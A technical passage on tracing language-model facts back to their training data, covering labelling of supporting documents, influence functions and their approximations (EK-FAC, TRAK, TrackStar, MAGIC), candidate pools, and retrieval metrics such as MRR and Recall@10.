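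Aliases help, but they can also introduce errors. Chang and colleagues took their facts from T-REx, a dataset that automatically links facts to sentences in Wikipedia, and accepted several versions of each answer. T-REx gives an average of 2.5 supporting sentences per fact among 19.6 million sentences, and Chang and colleagues note that automatic collection makes these labels noisy. One of their queries asks for the country of a place called "City". The expected answer is Finland, but any page about any city looks relevant.

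The expected answers can be wrong or incomplete. The 8-billion-parameter model got 1,592 of the queries wrong by the dataset's standard, but for 28.5% of them Chang and colleagues retrieved at least one passage that supported the model's answer, and many of these answers were also correct. For example, the model answered that Victoria Park is in the United Kingdom and the dataset listed Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. A researcher who treated such an answer as an error would be looking for the source of a mistake the model hadn't made.

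A more flexible approach is to have a second model judge whether a passage entails the fact, meaning that the fact follows from the passage. Chang and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model. They split each C4 passage into sentences, gave T5 three neighbouring sentences at a time together with the fact, and kept the highest score. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as support. This method can recognise "a native of Warsaw" without anyone having to anticipate the phrase. But if an article names Curie at the top and says "she was born in Warsaw" ten sentences later, no group of three sentences contains both, and T5 has to work out who "she" is without a name.

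Human readers can handle all these cases, but they are slow. Checking the top ten passages from three methods for each of Chang and colleagues' 5,415 queries would mean reading up to 162,450 passages, which would take about 2,700 hours at one minute each. Readers also disagree about borderline passages, so at least two of them should label some of the same ones. In the tests of OLMoTrace, GPT-4o gave the first document an average score of 1.73 out of 3, while the one human expert gave it 1.90. With only one human, there is no way to tell whether two people would have differed as much.

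### What the audit of the C4 labels measured

Chang and colleagues checked T5's judgments by hand. Annotators read 100 C4 passages that T5 had marked as supporting a fact and 100 that it had marked as not supporting one, without knowing which were which. They disagreed with T5 on 13 of the passages marked as supporting and 11 of those marked as not supporting. Of these 24 errors, 13 involved passages that imply the fact without strictly stating it.

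Chang and colleagues call these figures a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%, but the terms usually mean something else. A false positive rate is normally the share of unsupportive passages that a test accepts, and a false negative rate is the share of supporting passages that it rejects. Here, 13% of the passages T5 accepted were unsupportive, and 11% of the passages it rejected were supporting. To work out the share of supporting passages that T5 missed, one also needs to know how many passages it accepted and how many it rejected.

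Suppose a search returns 1,000 passages and T5 accepts 300 of them. At the audited rates, 261 of the accepted passages and 77 of the 700 rejected ones support the fact, so T5 has found 77% of the 338 supporting passages. If it accepts only 100 of the 1,000 at the same rates, it finds 87 supporting passages and misses 99, so it has found 47%.

The 11% also cannot apply to C4 as a whole, because about 40 million of the 365 million passages would then state the average queried fact. The annotators must have read passages that were already fairly close to the queries, and the error rate could be quite different for other passages. The samples are also small, at 100 passages each, so the 95% confidence intervals run from about 8% to 21% for accepted passages and from 6% to 19% for rejected ones. The labels are good enough to show large differences between attribution methods, but a difference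 of a few percentage points might come from errors in the labels.

### How missed labels lower a good method's score

Missed labels do the most damage when they affect one attribution method more than another. In an illustrative example, two methods are each run on 100 queries and scored by Recall@10, here the share of queries for which a labelled supporting document appears in the top ten. For 80 of the queries, each method's top ten contains exactly one document that states the fact, so both methods should score 80%.

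Suppose the researcher labels only documents containing the exact sentence. The first method finds supporting documents regardless of wording, and half of those it finds contain the sentence, so its measured score is 40%. The other method ranks documents by shared words, so 90% of the supporting documents it finds contain the sentence, and it scores 72%. The labelling creates a 32-point gap between two equally good methods.

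The problem is less severe for repeated facts. If the first method returned three supporting documents for each successful query, each with a 50% chance of being labelled, at least one would be labelled seven times out of eight, and the score would rise to 70%. Missing labels lower the mean reciprocal rank more, because it depends on the position of the first labelled document. If the document at rank 1 is an unlabelled paraphrase and the first labelled document is at rank 4, the query scores 0.25 instead of 1.

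The best remedy for missing labels is to pool the top results of every method, hide which method found each document, and have people read the unlabelled ones. This takes far less reading than labelling the whole corpus, and it focuses on the documents where labelling errors would change the comparison.

### Completing text that the model never saw as a whole

A model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on an exact copy, so a document that matches the model's output exactly may not be its source. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. (This is a different Liu from the developer of infini-gram.) They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with the next 25 exactly.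 The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them word for word.

The corpus contained passages similar to the deleted sequences. Many of the sequences came from pages built on templates, such as a genealogy site that repeats the same questions for every surname, so a model trained on one family's page can complete another's. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues searched for near-copies of a few randomly chosen sequences and found some in every case. When they instead deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, only about 1% of the completions remained, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But that filter removed about 31% of the training data, so it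 is hardly a practical way to trace a source.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with the smallest OLMo 2 model, which they retrained on 210 billion tokens. They removed exact copies of 1,000 memorised sequences from the training data, and the new model still completed 74.4% of them. The higher figure may reflect the larger training set, which gives a sequence more chances to have near-copies. The type of text may also matter, since many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which would have far more near-copies than a distinctive sentence from a single blog post. Both experiments began with memorised text, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary output.

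An exact match identifies a plausible source, but the model might have produced the same words without it. The model can learn the same text from any of several near-copies, just as it can learn Curie's birthplace from any of the many pages that give it, so it makes more sense to treat a group of near-copies as one source and to remove or credit them together.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a passage is original because search finds no match. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of a recent text, replacing tokens at random or changing the case of letters so that no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After a little fine-tuning on these copies, models could reproduce the original text. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could do this when about half of the tokens had been replaced. These copies were artificial,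 but less extreme versions, such as bad transcriptions and excerpts, are common on the web.

Whether a text counts as absent from a corpus therefore depends partly on the definition used. For their membership tests, Shi and colleagues treated a text as unseen if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences occurred in OLMo 2's training data. An earlier benchmark, MIMIR, allowed up to 80%. Under the 20% rule, none of their candidate texts from two of the sources, arXiv papers and a collection of mathematical proofs and code, qualified as unseen.

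### Invented facts and natural facts

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by inventing the facts, as in benchmarks such as FTRACE-Synth and FakeWiki. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built FakeWiki from 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles that language models wrote about people, places and events that don't exist. They removed near-duplicates and used a language model to discard any title that seemed to refer to something real. They then continued pretraining nine existing models on this text and asked the models questions about it.

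Li and colleagues also wrote versions of every article to make labelling by keyword difficult. Some reword the same facts and others put them into a new context, and both kinds count as valid sources. "Anti-documents" keep the topic, the name and much of the wording, but leave out or change the facts needed to answer the questions, so they count as wrong. Some of the questions were also deliberately disguised. On average, the strongest of 11 text-search methods had a valid source in its top ten for 37.3% of questions. A ranking model that Li and colleagues trained on labelled examples reached 52.2%, but it had learned from other articles in the same collection, so it might do less well on the open web.

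FakeWiki's labels record which documents support an answer, and Li and colleagues describe influence as a separate, complementary question. They trained the models on the articles and their variants. If the training data included the anti-documents, a model could have learned the name, the topic or even an altered fact from one of them and then repeated it. The benchmark would count an influence method as wrong for ranking that anti-document first, even though the method had correctly identified what influenced the model.

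The sources for invented facts are also less messy than those for real ones. The web contains thousands of pages on Marie Curie, some of them wrong, and the model trained on them at scattered points over trillions of tokens. In FakeWiki, the models trained on a small collection three times, just before the test. A method may also look far better with a small set of candidates. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an existing gradient-based method, with 300 distracting sentences per fact, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, it fell to 0.001.

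Bordt and Pawelczyk planted invented facts in a real pretraining run. Among the run's 210 billion tokens, they scattered about 26 million tokens of text on subjects such as the 40th government of Mars. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured how well the model knew the facts and adjusted how often they would appear. The surrounding data was real, and the researchers knew which documents contained the facts. However, the final model answered only 25% of the questions correctly, so there are few correct answers to trace. The facts were also new to the web, so nobody had misquoted them or written about them in another language.

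Invented facts are therefore best for ruling methods out. If a method can't find the source of an invented fact among a few thousand documents, missing labels or unknown pages can't explain the failure. A method that passes still has to work on natural facts, where each low score needs checking because the labels may be at fault.

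## Computing attribution scores across a pretraining corpus

After a researcher labels the supporting documents, the attribution method has to score them along with many others. Most gradient-based methods are based on the influence function and differ in which parts of its formula they approximate. Approximation is necessary with billions of parameters and hundreds of millions of documents, but each approximation can change which documents rank highest.

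### The influence function step by step

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The derivation starts from a model whose training has found the parameters θ* that make the average loss over N documents as low as possible. Now give one document, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

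average loss over the N documents + ε × L(z, θ)

Here L(z, θ) is the loss on z with parameters θ. Setting ε to 1/N has the same effect as adding a second copy of z to the corpus, and setting it to −1/N has the same effect as removing z.

Since θ* is a minimum, the gradient of the average loss there is zero. The extra term adds a pull of ε × g, where g is the gradient of the loss on z. The parameters therefore shift by a small amount Δ, and the further they move, the more strongly the rest of the corpus pulls them back. For small shifts this opposing pull is about H × Δ, where H is the curvature matrix, also called the Hessian. The parameters settle where the two pulls cancel, so H × Δ + ε × g = 0, which gives

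Δ = −ε × H⁻¹ × g

H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, the matrix that undoes multiplication by H. The last step goes from the parameters to the answer. Let f be the log-probability of "Warsaw" after the Curie prompt, which is the query's loss with the sign reversed, and let q be the gradient of f. The shift changes f by about q · Δ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Dividing by ε gives the change per unit of extra weight:

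influence of z on the query = −q · (H⁻¹ × g)

The minus sign is there because g points towards parameters that make z less probable, and training moves in the opposite direction. A positive score means more weight on z would make "Warsaw" more likely.

H has one row and one column for every parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the slope of the loss for one parameter changes as another parameter moves. H accounts for how the rest of the corpus constrains the model. Where curvature is high, even a small shift would raise the loss on many other documents, so one extra document can hardly move the model. A single document can move it a long way where curvature is low, because the other documents barely constrain it there.

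A hypothetical model has two parameters. The first controls a common pattern in English that nearly every document trains, and its curvature is 10. The second controls what follows Marie Curie's name, and its curvature is 0.1. The query depends equally on both, so q = (1, 1).

| Document | Gradient g | Without curvature, −q · g | With curvature, −q · (H⁻¹ × g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page of ordinary English | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
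| Page about Curie's childhood | (0, −1) | 1 | 10 |

The gradients alone give a tie, and dividing by the curvature puts the Curie page ahead by a factor of 100. Real networks do not store facts in single parameters, but the same division applies along combinations of parameters.

### Replacing the curvature matrix

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 billion billion entries, so no computer can store it, and it may not have an inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H⁻¹ with (G + λI)⁻¹. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation of H that treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and has no negative curvature. The damping term λI adds λ to the curvature in every direction, which prevents division by zero. With λ = 0.1, the Curie page's score in the example falls from 10 to 5, while the other page's score stays at about 0.1. Damping therefore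 reduces scores most in directions that few documents constrain, where we would expect rare facts to lie.

Leaving out the curvature takes the least computation. Gradient similarity takes the dot product of the two gradients, and TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, so it can also pick up documents that mattered early in training. When Grosse and colleagues tried plain gradient products on a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked sequences had no noticeable relationship to the query.

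Earlier influence-function software approximated the inverse with an iterative procedure that could take thousands of steps per query, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which does most of its computation once per model. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its output. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million parameters, so its full block of G would have 4.5 quadrillion entries, while the two small matrices have 285 million in total. EK-FAC then uses measured gradients to correct the curvature along each direction these matrices define.

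EK-FAC achieves these savings by ignoring interactions between layers. Grosse and colleagues also scored only the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives an idea of how that restriction affects accuracy and speed. On a model with 1.6 million parameters, using only the MLP parameters lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 and cut scoring time by about a quarter.

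With EK-FAC, the query side of the calculation takes little compute, but every candidate document still needs its own gradient. Computing gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much work as one pass of training, which Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) note in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* often costs more than $1 million. Grosse and colleagues compress the query gradients so that hundreds of queries can share one scan of the documents, but any query added later requires another full scan.

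### Storing a gradient for every document

A researcher can avoid repeated scans of the corpus by computing each document's gradient once and storing it, but each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the gradients of just 10,000 documents for a 7-billion-parameter model would occupy 140 terabytes. Most methods therefore use random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix of random numbers to reduce it from billions of numbers to a few thousand. Dot products of the projected gradients stay close to those of the originals, and keeping more numbers makes them more accurate.

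*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) combines random projection with a linear approximation of the network that uses the network's own gradients as input features. This allows it to use an accurate existing statistical formula for the effect of removing one example from a simple linear classifier. Because the curvature matrix is computed from the projected gradients, it is small enough to invert. *TRAK* also averages over a handful of separately trained models, which is practical for an image classifier but not for a large pretrained language model.

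TRAK's retrieval score collapsed when Chang and colleagues used all 19.6 million sentences as candidates. They traced the failure largely to TRAK applying a correction to whole passages instead of individual tokens, and to its lack of unit normalisation, which would stop documents with large gradients from dominating.

The projection matrix can itself be too large to store. Reducing the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to 4,096 numbers would require a 128-terabyte matrix. A layer's gradient is built from the two quantities that EK-FAC uses, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its output. LoGra, designed by Choe and colleagues, projects each of these separately and never forms the full gradient. Its projection matrices take about 1 gigabyte, and in a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1 billion tokens of data, LoGra was up to 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC.

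### TrackStar and its corrections

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, uses a similar projection and several corrections. It starts from the gradient of the loss, added up over all the tokens of a document (for a query, over the tokens of the answer only), and computes

vector = R^(−1/2) × P × (gradient / √V), scaled to length 1

score = document's vector · query's vector

V is the optimizer's running estimate of each parameter's squared gradient. Dividing gradients by √V stops a few parameters with consistently large gradients from dominating the score. This is a crude curvature correction, since it uses only one number per parameter. TrackStar applies it before the projection mixes the parameters together, so it can still act on individual outliers.

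The random projection P groups the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model into eight blocks and treats each block's attention and MLP parameters separately. It reduces each of the 16 resulting pieces to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, for a total of 65,536. The results for this model were still improving at that size, but Chang and colleagues stopped there because of memory limits.

R is a small curvature matrix that combines the gradients of the documents with those of the queries:

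R = w × R(queries) + (1 − w) × R(documents)

Queries about birthplaces all share a template, and without the first term, documents that merely resemble the template tend to rank high. For the C4 corpus, Chang and colleagues set w to 0.99, which downweights roughly the 1,000 strongest components that the queries share. A document's score for the Curie query therefore depends on which other queries are in the test. The researchers call the choice of what to downweight somewhat subjective.

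Unit normalisation scales each gradient to length 1, so only its direction affects the score. Without it, long documents with large gradients rank near the top for many unrelated queries. But a document with a large gradient may really have changed the model more, and the normalised score no longer estimates the size of any change. In Chang and colleagues' one-step training test, documents retrieved with normalisation raised the probability of the answer more on average than those retrieved without it, so the large gradients were probably mostly noise.

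Some noise remains after these corrections. For example, when asked for the language of the word "Présent", the model wrongly answered English. The third-ranked document for that answer was a page that repeats the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in" over and over, followed by the names of languages. Because gradients add up over a passage, many repetitions of a loosely relevant sentence can outscore a single clear statement.

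TrackStar stores one vector for each of the 365 million passages in C4:

365,000,000 × 65,536 = 23.9 trillion numbers

At four bytes per number, that is 95.7 terabytes. Chang and colleagues report 87 terabytes, which matches if they used binary terabytes of about 1.1 trillion bytes. The index is roughly 300 times as large as C4 stored as two-byte tokens. With vectors of the same length, the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo 2 32B's training data would need about 839 terabytes, compared with 32 terabytes for an infini-gram index of the same data.

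Some newer estimators need much less computation and storage. RISE, by Ran and colleagues, uses only the model's output layer, whose gradient can be calculated from the model's predictions without computing gradients for the layers below. Its index is up to 112 times smaller than that of RapidIn, a method that stores compressed gradients, and Ran and colleagues applied it to OLMo models with up to 32 billion parameters. They chose the output layer because its gradients are far larger than those of an average layer. But a large gradient need not mean a large influence. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about evenly over the layers they scored, and that the middle layers linked texts that are related in meaning but share few words, so RISE may miss some of those links.

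*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small text model to imitate the rankings of a gradient method. The small model scores documents 18 to 35 times faster than LoGra, but its performance drops sharply on kinds of text it was not trained on, a serious weakness for a web corpus.

### Objections to the formula, and a reply

The derivation assumes that training ended at a single lowest point. Developers stop training a language model before it gets there, and a model with so many parameters has many solutions that fit the data about equally well. As a result, the loss has zero or negative curvature in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the original formula is undefined under these conditions. The formula also applies only near the solution reached from one random seed.

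Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why influence scores so often disagree with retraining. They split the disagreement into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the formula starts from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- Training had not finished, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.
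- The formula uses a straight-line approximation.
- Software inverts the curvature matrix only approximately.

The starting point, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the disagreement across tasks that included image classification and language modelling. The other two sources were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions mostly give accurate estimates of a different quantity.

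The scores estimate the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. To compute it, one starts from the trained model and gives the document slightly more weight, while penalising changes in the model's predictions on the training data and movement away from the trained parameters. In the Curie example, the PBRF measures how the trained model would change if one page counted a little more and the rest of what it had learned stayed roughly the same, whereas retraining measures what a new model would learn without the page.

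For someone who wants to know why this particular model answers "Warsaw", the PBRF may be more useful than retraining, which adds the randomness of a new run. To test attribution scores against it, Grosse and colleagues computed the PBRF approximately for the 810-million-parameter model, and EK-FAC's scores correlated with it better than plain gradient products did. But they did not test how well the PBRF describes real training, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations that happen while a model learns.

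The distinction matters for facts that a model learns early. A model that has been confident of Curie's birthplace since the first tenth of training may have almost no gradient on the pages that state it. A score near zero is then a correct estimate of the PBRF, but it would mislead someone trying to find where the model learned the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why TrackStar retrieved fewer supporting documents for the most common facts than for moderately common ones.

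Errors in inverting the curvature matrix may also matter more for large language models than they did in the 2022 experiments. Kachler and colleagues cite Li and others (2025, not the FakeWiki group), who found consistent performance problems with influence functions on language models and blamed them partly on these errors.

### Following the path of training

Another response to the objections is to drop the assumption of a minimum and trace each document's effect during training. When the model trains on document z at step t with learning rate (step size) η, the update moves the parameters by −η × g. Each later step multiplies this displacement by (I − η × H), where η and H are that step's own learning rate and curvature matrix. This shrinks the displacement in directions of high curvature. If η times the curvature is 0.001 in some direction, less than 0.01% of the displacement in that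 direction remains after 10,000 more steps, compared with about 90% if it is 0.00001.

This calculation also explains where the inverse in the influence function comes from. If the curvature in some direction is always h and the document returns at every step, the displacements add up to

η × (1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …) = 1/h

times the gradient, which is the division by curvature in the original formula. Influence functions are thus roughly the special case in which training has run for long enough under constant conditions. Pretraining followed by mid-training on different data is not like that. An influence function computed at the final checkpoint has no means of separating the stages.

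The exact calculation requires the parameters from every training step, which would take up about 6 petabytes for the 8-billion-parameter C4 model, trained for 187,000 steps. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) approximate this calculation with a method called SOURCE. It divides training into segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each one, so it needs only a few checkpoints (six in the experiments). Pythia and the OLMo models come with enough checkpoints. But as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson*, developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final one, so outsiders can use SOURCE only for fine-tuning they do themselves.

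MAGIC avoids the segment approximation by differentiating through the entire training run. It saves enough intermediate states during training to reconstruct every step, then works backwards from the query's loss through each update to the weight of each document. The result is a metagradient with one number per document. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the metagradient predicts the effect of removing any subset of the documents.

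The method in *MAGIC* (2025) requires a complete, repeatable rerun of training, not just the released files. According to the paper, each query also needs its own forward and backward pass through training, so Chang and colleagues' 5,415 queries would need 5,415 of them. On a fine-tuned GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues found that MAGIC's scores agreed with retraining far better than those of the next best method, SOURCE, which was followed by EK-FAC and then TrackStar. They advise using the method closest to full differentiation that the available compute allows. Almost no one has enough compute to run MAGIC for pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens.

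Methods that follow the training path can also be wrong. In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed one document from one update, repeated the rest of the run exactly, and compared the actual change in loss with the prediction. They found that existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all current models with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's steps and carries over momentum from earlier ones. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, adapting the formula to AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate.

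Even the adapted formula became less accurate as the learning rate increased. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest rate and 0.28 at a rate 12 times higher. Errors also grew with the number of training steps remaining. Pretraining involves far more steps than these experiments, so predictions about documents from early in pretraining are probably the least reliable.

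### Which documents get a score

The number of documents to score is now a bigger obstacle than model size. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several gradient methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs, but each run scored only 512 training sequences. A method's candidate pool is the set of documents it scores. Chang and colleagues used all of C4 as the candidate pool, whereas most studies use a random sample or a set chosen by word matching.

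Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million randomly chosen sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, which would be 0.1% of the training data of OLMo 2 32B. They judged this sufficient because, for most queries, highly influential sequences were common enough that scanning about 5 million sequences found as many as a word-matching filter did. Such a sample can show what sorts of text influence an answer, but it is much less suitable for checking whether the sources of a rare fact rank highly, because it may not contain any of them. The table gives the probability that a random sample of 10 million documents misses every supporting document.

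| Supporting documents in the corpus | C4, 365 million passages | OLMo 2 32B, 3.2 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 97% |
| 100 | 6% | 73% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 4% |

About 1,000 of Chang and colleagues' queries concern facts whose two entities appear together in at most ten C4 passages. Even a perfect method would fail on most of these if it scored only a sample of 10 million passages.

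Filtering by word matching selects documents that share words with the query. Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 sequences with the highest scores on a variant of BM25, and they warn that this filtering "significantly biases the results". Two queries may appear to have different influential documents only because the filter picked different candidates. A page calling Maria Skłodowska "a native of the Polish capital" would probably not pass the filter, however much it influenced the model.

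Filtering the pool with BM25 also biases any comparison with an influence method in BM25's favor. BM25's top ten documents always pass the filter, so its result is the same as on the full corpus, but the influence method can never retrieve a supporting document that BM25 ranked below 10,000.

The filter can also make the influence method look much better than it is. Suppose the method is noisy and scores one in a million irrelevant documents above the best supporting document. Across all of C4, about 365 irrelevant documents would rank above the supporting one. In a pool of 10,000, there would almost certainly be none, and the method would appear to have put the right document first, mostly because BM25 had already discarded the other 365 million documents.

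A better pool combines a random sample with every supporting document that exact search and labelling have found. The researcher can then estimate each supporting document's rank in the full corpus. If the sample contains 10 million of C4's 365 million passages, each sampled passage represents about 36.5 passages in C4, so four irrelevant passages above the supporting document suggest about 146 in the corpus. A document that comes first in the pool could still rank around 100th in the corpus, well outside the top ten that most tests count. Even if 110 passages in C4 outranked it, a sample of this size would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

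## Scoring whether a method finds the documents that state a fact

After a method ranks a pool of candidate documents, a researcher who has labelled the supporting documents can check how near the top they appear. Studies of factual queries usually report this as mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and Recall@k. On most benchmarks BM25, which doesn't use the model, scores higher than gradient-based methods. Either the gradient-based methods fail to find the sources, or factual queries suit a search for shared words.

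### Mean reciprocal rank and Recall@k

As a formula, MRR is the average of the queries' reciprocal ranks:

MRR = (1 / Q) × sum over the Q queries of 1 / (rank of the first supporting document)

Suppose a method ranks a pool for three queries about birthplaces, with these results:

| Query | Ranks of the supporting documents | Reciprocal rank | Any in the top 10? | Share in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
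| Marie Curie | 1, 3, 8, 40 | 1.000 | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| Frédéric Chopin | 5 | 0.200 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Joseph Conrad | 30, 200 | 0.033 | No | 0 of 2 |
| Average | | 0.411 | 0.667 | 0.583 |

The MRR is 0.411, and most of it comes from the Curie query. If the first document for that query dropped from rank 1 to rank 2, the MRR would fall by 0.167. Deleting the Conrad document at rank 30 would lower the MRR by only about 0.01.

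Researchers calculate Recall@k in more than one way. Chang and colleagues count the share of queries with at least one supporting document in the top k, so Recall@10 in the example is 0.667. Others calculate the share of each query's supporting documents that reach the top k, then average across queries, which gives 0.583. Yu and colleagues use a stricter version called Recall@N, where N is the number of supporting documents the query has. The Curie query has four supporting documents and two of them are in the top four, so it scores 0.5. The other two queries score zero, so the average is 0.167. Because the same ranking gives three different scores, recall figures from studies that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

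### Facts that a model learned in fine-tuning

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first quantitative benchmark for this task in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They needed facts whose source they knew, so they fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model from Google, on Wikipedia sentences with one name blanked out. They kept only the facts that the model got right after fine-tuning but had got wrong before it, when the right answer was not among its top three guesses. The model had probably learned these facts from the fine-tuning sentences.

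Computing gradients for all 1.56 million training examples would have taken too long, so the evaluation used a smaller pool for each query. The pool contained every supporting example, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. BM25's score on this pool is the same as on the full set. The other methods' scores are upper bounds, because adding the missing examples could only lower the ranks of the supporting ones.

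Even with this advantage, the gradient method, TracIn, did worse than BM25, which reached an MRR of 0.776. TracIn reached 0.486 with checkpoints from the fine-tuning run and 0.624 with checkpoints from pretraining. Comparing the model's internal states gave 0.643 at best. Adding those scores to TracIn's gave 0.677, and only this combination matched BM25 on Recall@10 (0.617 against 0.609).

TracIn traced the facts better through a model that had not yet learned them, probably because a fact produces almost no gradient once the model knows it well. Akyürek and colleagues call this problem saturation.

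A second test used invented facts, which the model could not have learned beforehand and which shared fewer words with the queries. Each made-up entity had four spellings, so a query about "entity-3300" might have a source that calls it "entity-MMMCCC". TracIn had an MRR of 1.00 on this test, and BM25 had 0.877. Of TracIn's top ten results, 99.5% were supporting examples, compared with 52% of BM25's. TracIn's Recall@10 was only 0.08 because each fact had far more than ten supporting examples. TracIn's scores are still upper bounds from a pool of a few hundred examples, so its lead is less certain than it looks.

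### Ranking every document for an 8-billion-parameter model

Earlier studies of models with billions of parameters, including those by Grosse et al. and Ruis et al., each traced fewer than 100 outputs through a sample of the corpus. Chang et al. traced 5,415 facts through the full corpus, with no word filter. They wrote a template for each type of fact, which produced prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and paired each prompt with the correct answer, whether or not the model would have given it.

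The test used two candidate sets. The first was T-REx's 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, which are not the model's training set, so this test shows only whether a method recognises relevant text. The second was the training set itself, all 365 million passages of C4, with labels from the T5 model.

Alongside MRR and Recall@10, the researchers measured influence with the tail-patch score. Starting from the finished model, they took one training step on a single retrieved document and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten documents for every query. A score of +1% means the probability rose by one percentage point, for example from 30% to 31%.

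Their comparison included Gecko, a Google model that converts texts to lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They also ran TrackStar with parts of its formula removed.

| Method | Wikipedia MRR | Wikipedia Recall@10 | Wikipedia tail-patch | C4 MRR | C4 Recall@10 | C4 tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
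| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02% | not run | not run | not run |
| TrackStar without its curvature matrix or unit normalisation | not run | not run | not run | 0.003 | 0.015 | +0.04% |
| TrackStar without its curvature matrix | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71% | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |
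| Labelled true sentences | | | +0.52% | | | |

On C4, BM25's MRR was twice TrackStar's, but a training step on TrackStar's documents raised the probability of the answer about 2.5 times as much as a step on BM25's. The same pattern held on Wikipedia with two other wordings of the prompts.

The last row shows that sentences stating a fact moved the model by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's picks. For only the top document per query, the figures were 0.89 and 1.90. A method with a perfect MRR on this set would therefore have chosen documents with less immediate effect on the model than TrackStar's. The tail-patch score measures the effect of one more training step on a finished model, which may differ from what the document contributed during pretraining.

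TrackStar's retrieval scores also don't show that it found the documents the model learned from. On Wikipedia, its MRR was 0.358 for facts the model answered correctly and 0.379 for those it got wrong. TrackStar therefore ranked the documents stating a fact just as high when they hadn't taught the model the answer. Its MRR seems to measure how well it finds text that would teach the fact.

#### How TRAK's score collapsed

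As described earlier, TRAK's MRR on the Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.401 to 0.001 when Chang and colleagues replaced 300 distracting sentences per fact with the full set. Training on the sentences TRAK picked also slightly lowered the probability of the right answer.

Like a filtered pool, the small pool hid the problem by leaving out most of the irrelevant sentences that could outrank the source. Applying TRAK's passage-level correction to each token instead raised the MRR from 0.001 to 0.122, and normalisation accounted for most of the remaining gap to the better gradient methods. TrackStar without normalisation also had a near-zero MRR, which is further evidence that normalisation matters at this scale.

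#### What the gradient methods returned instead

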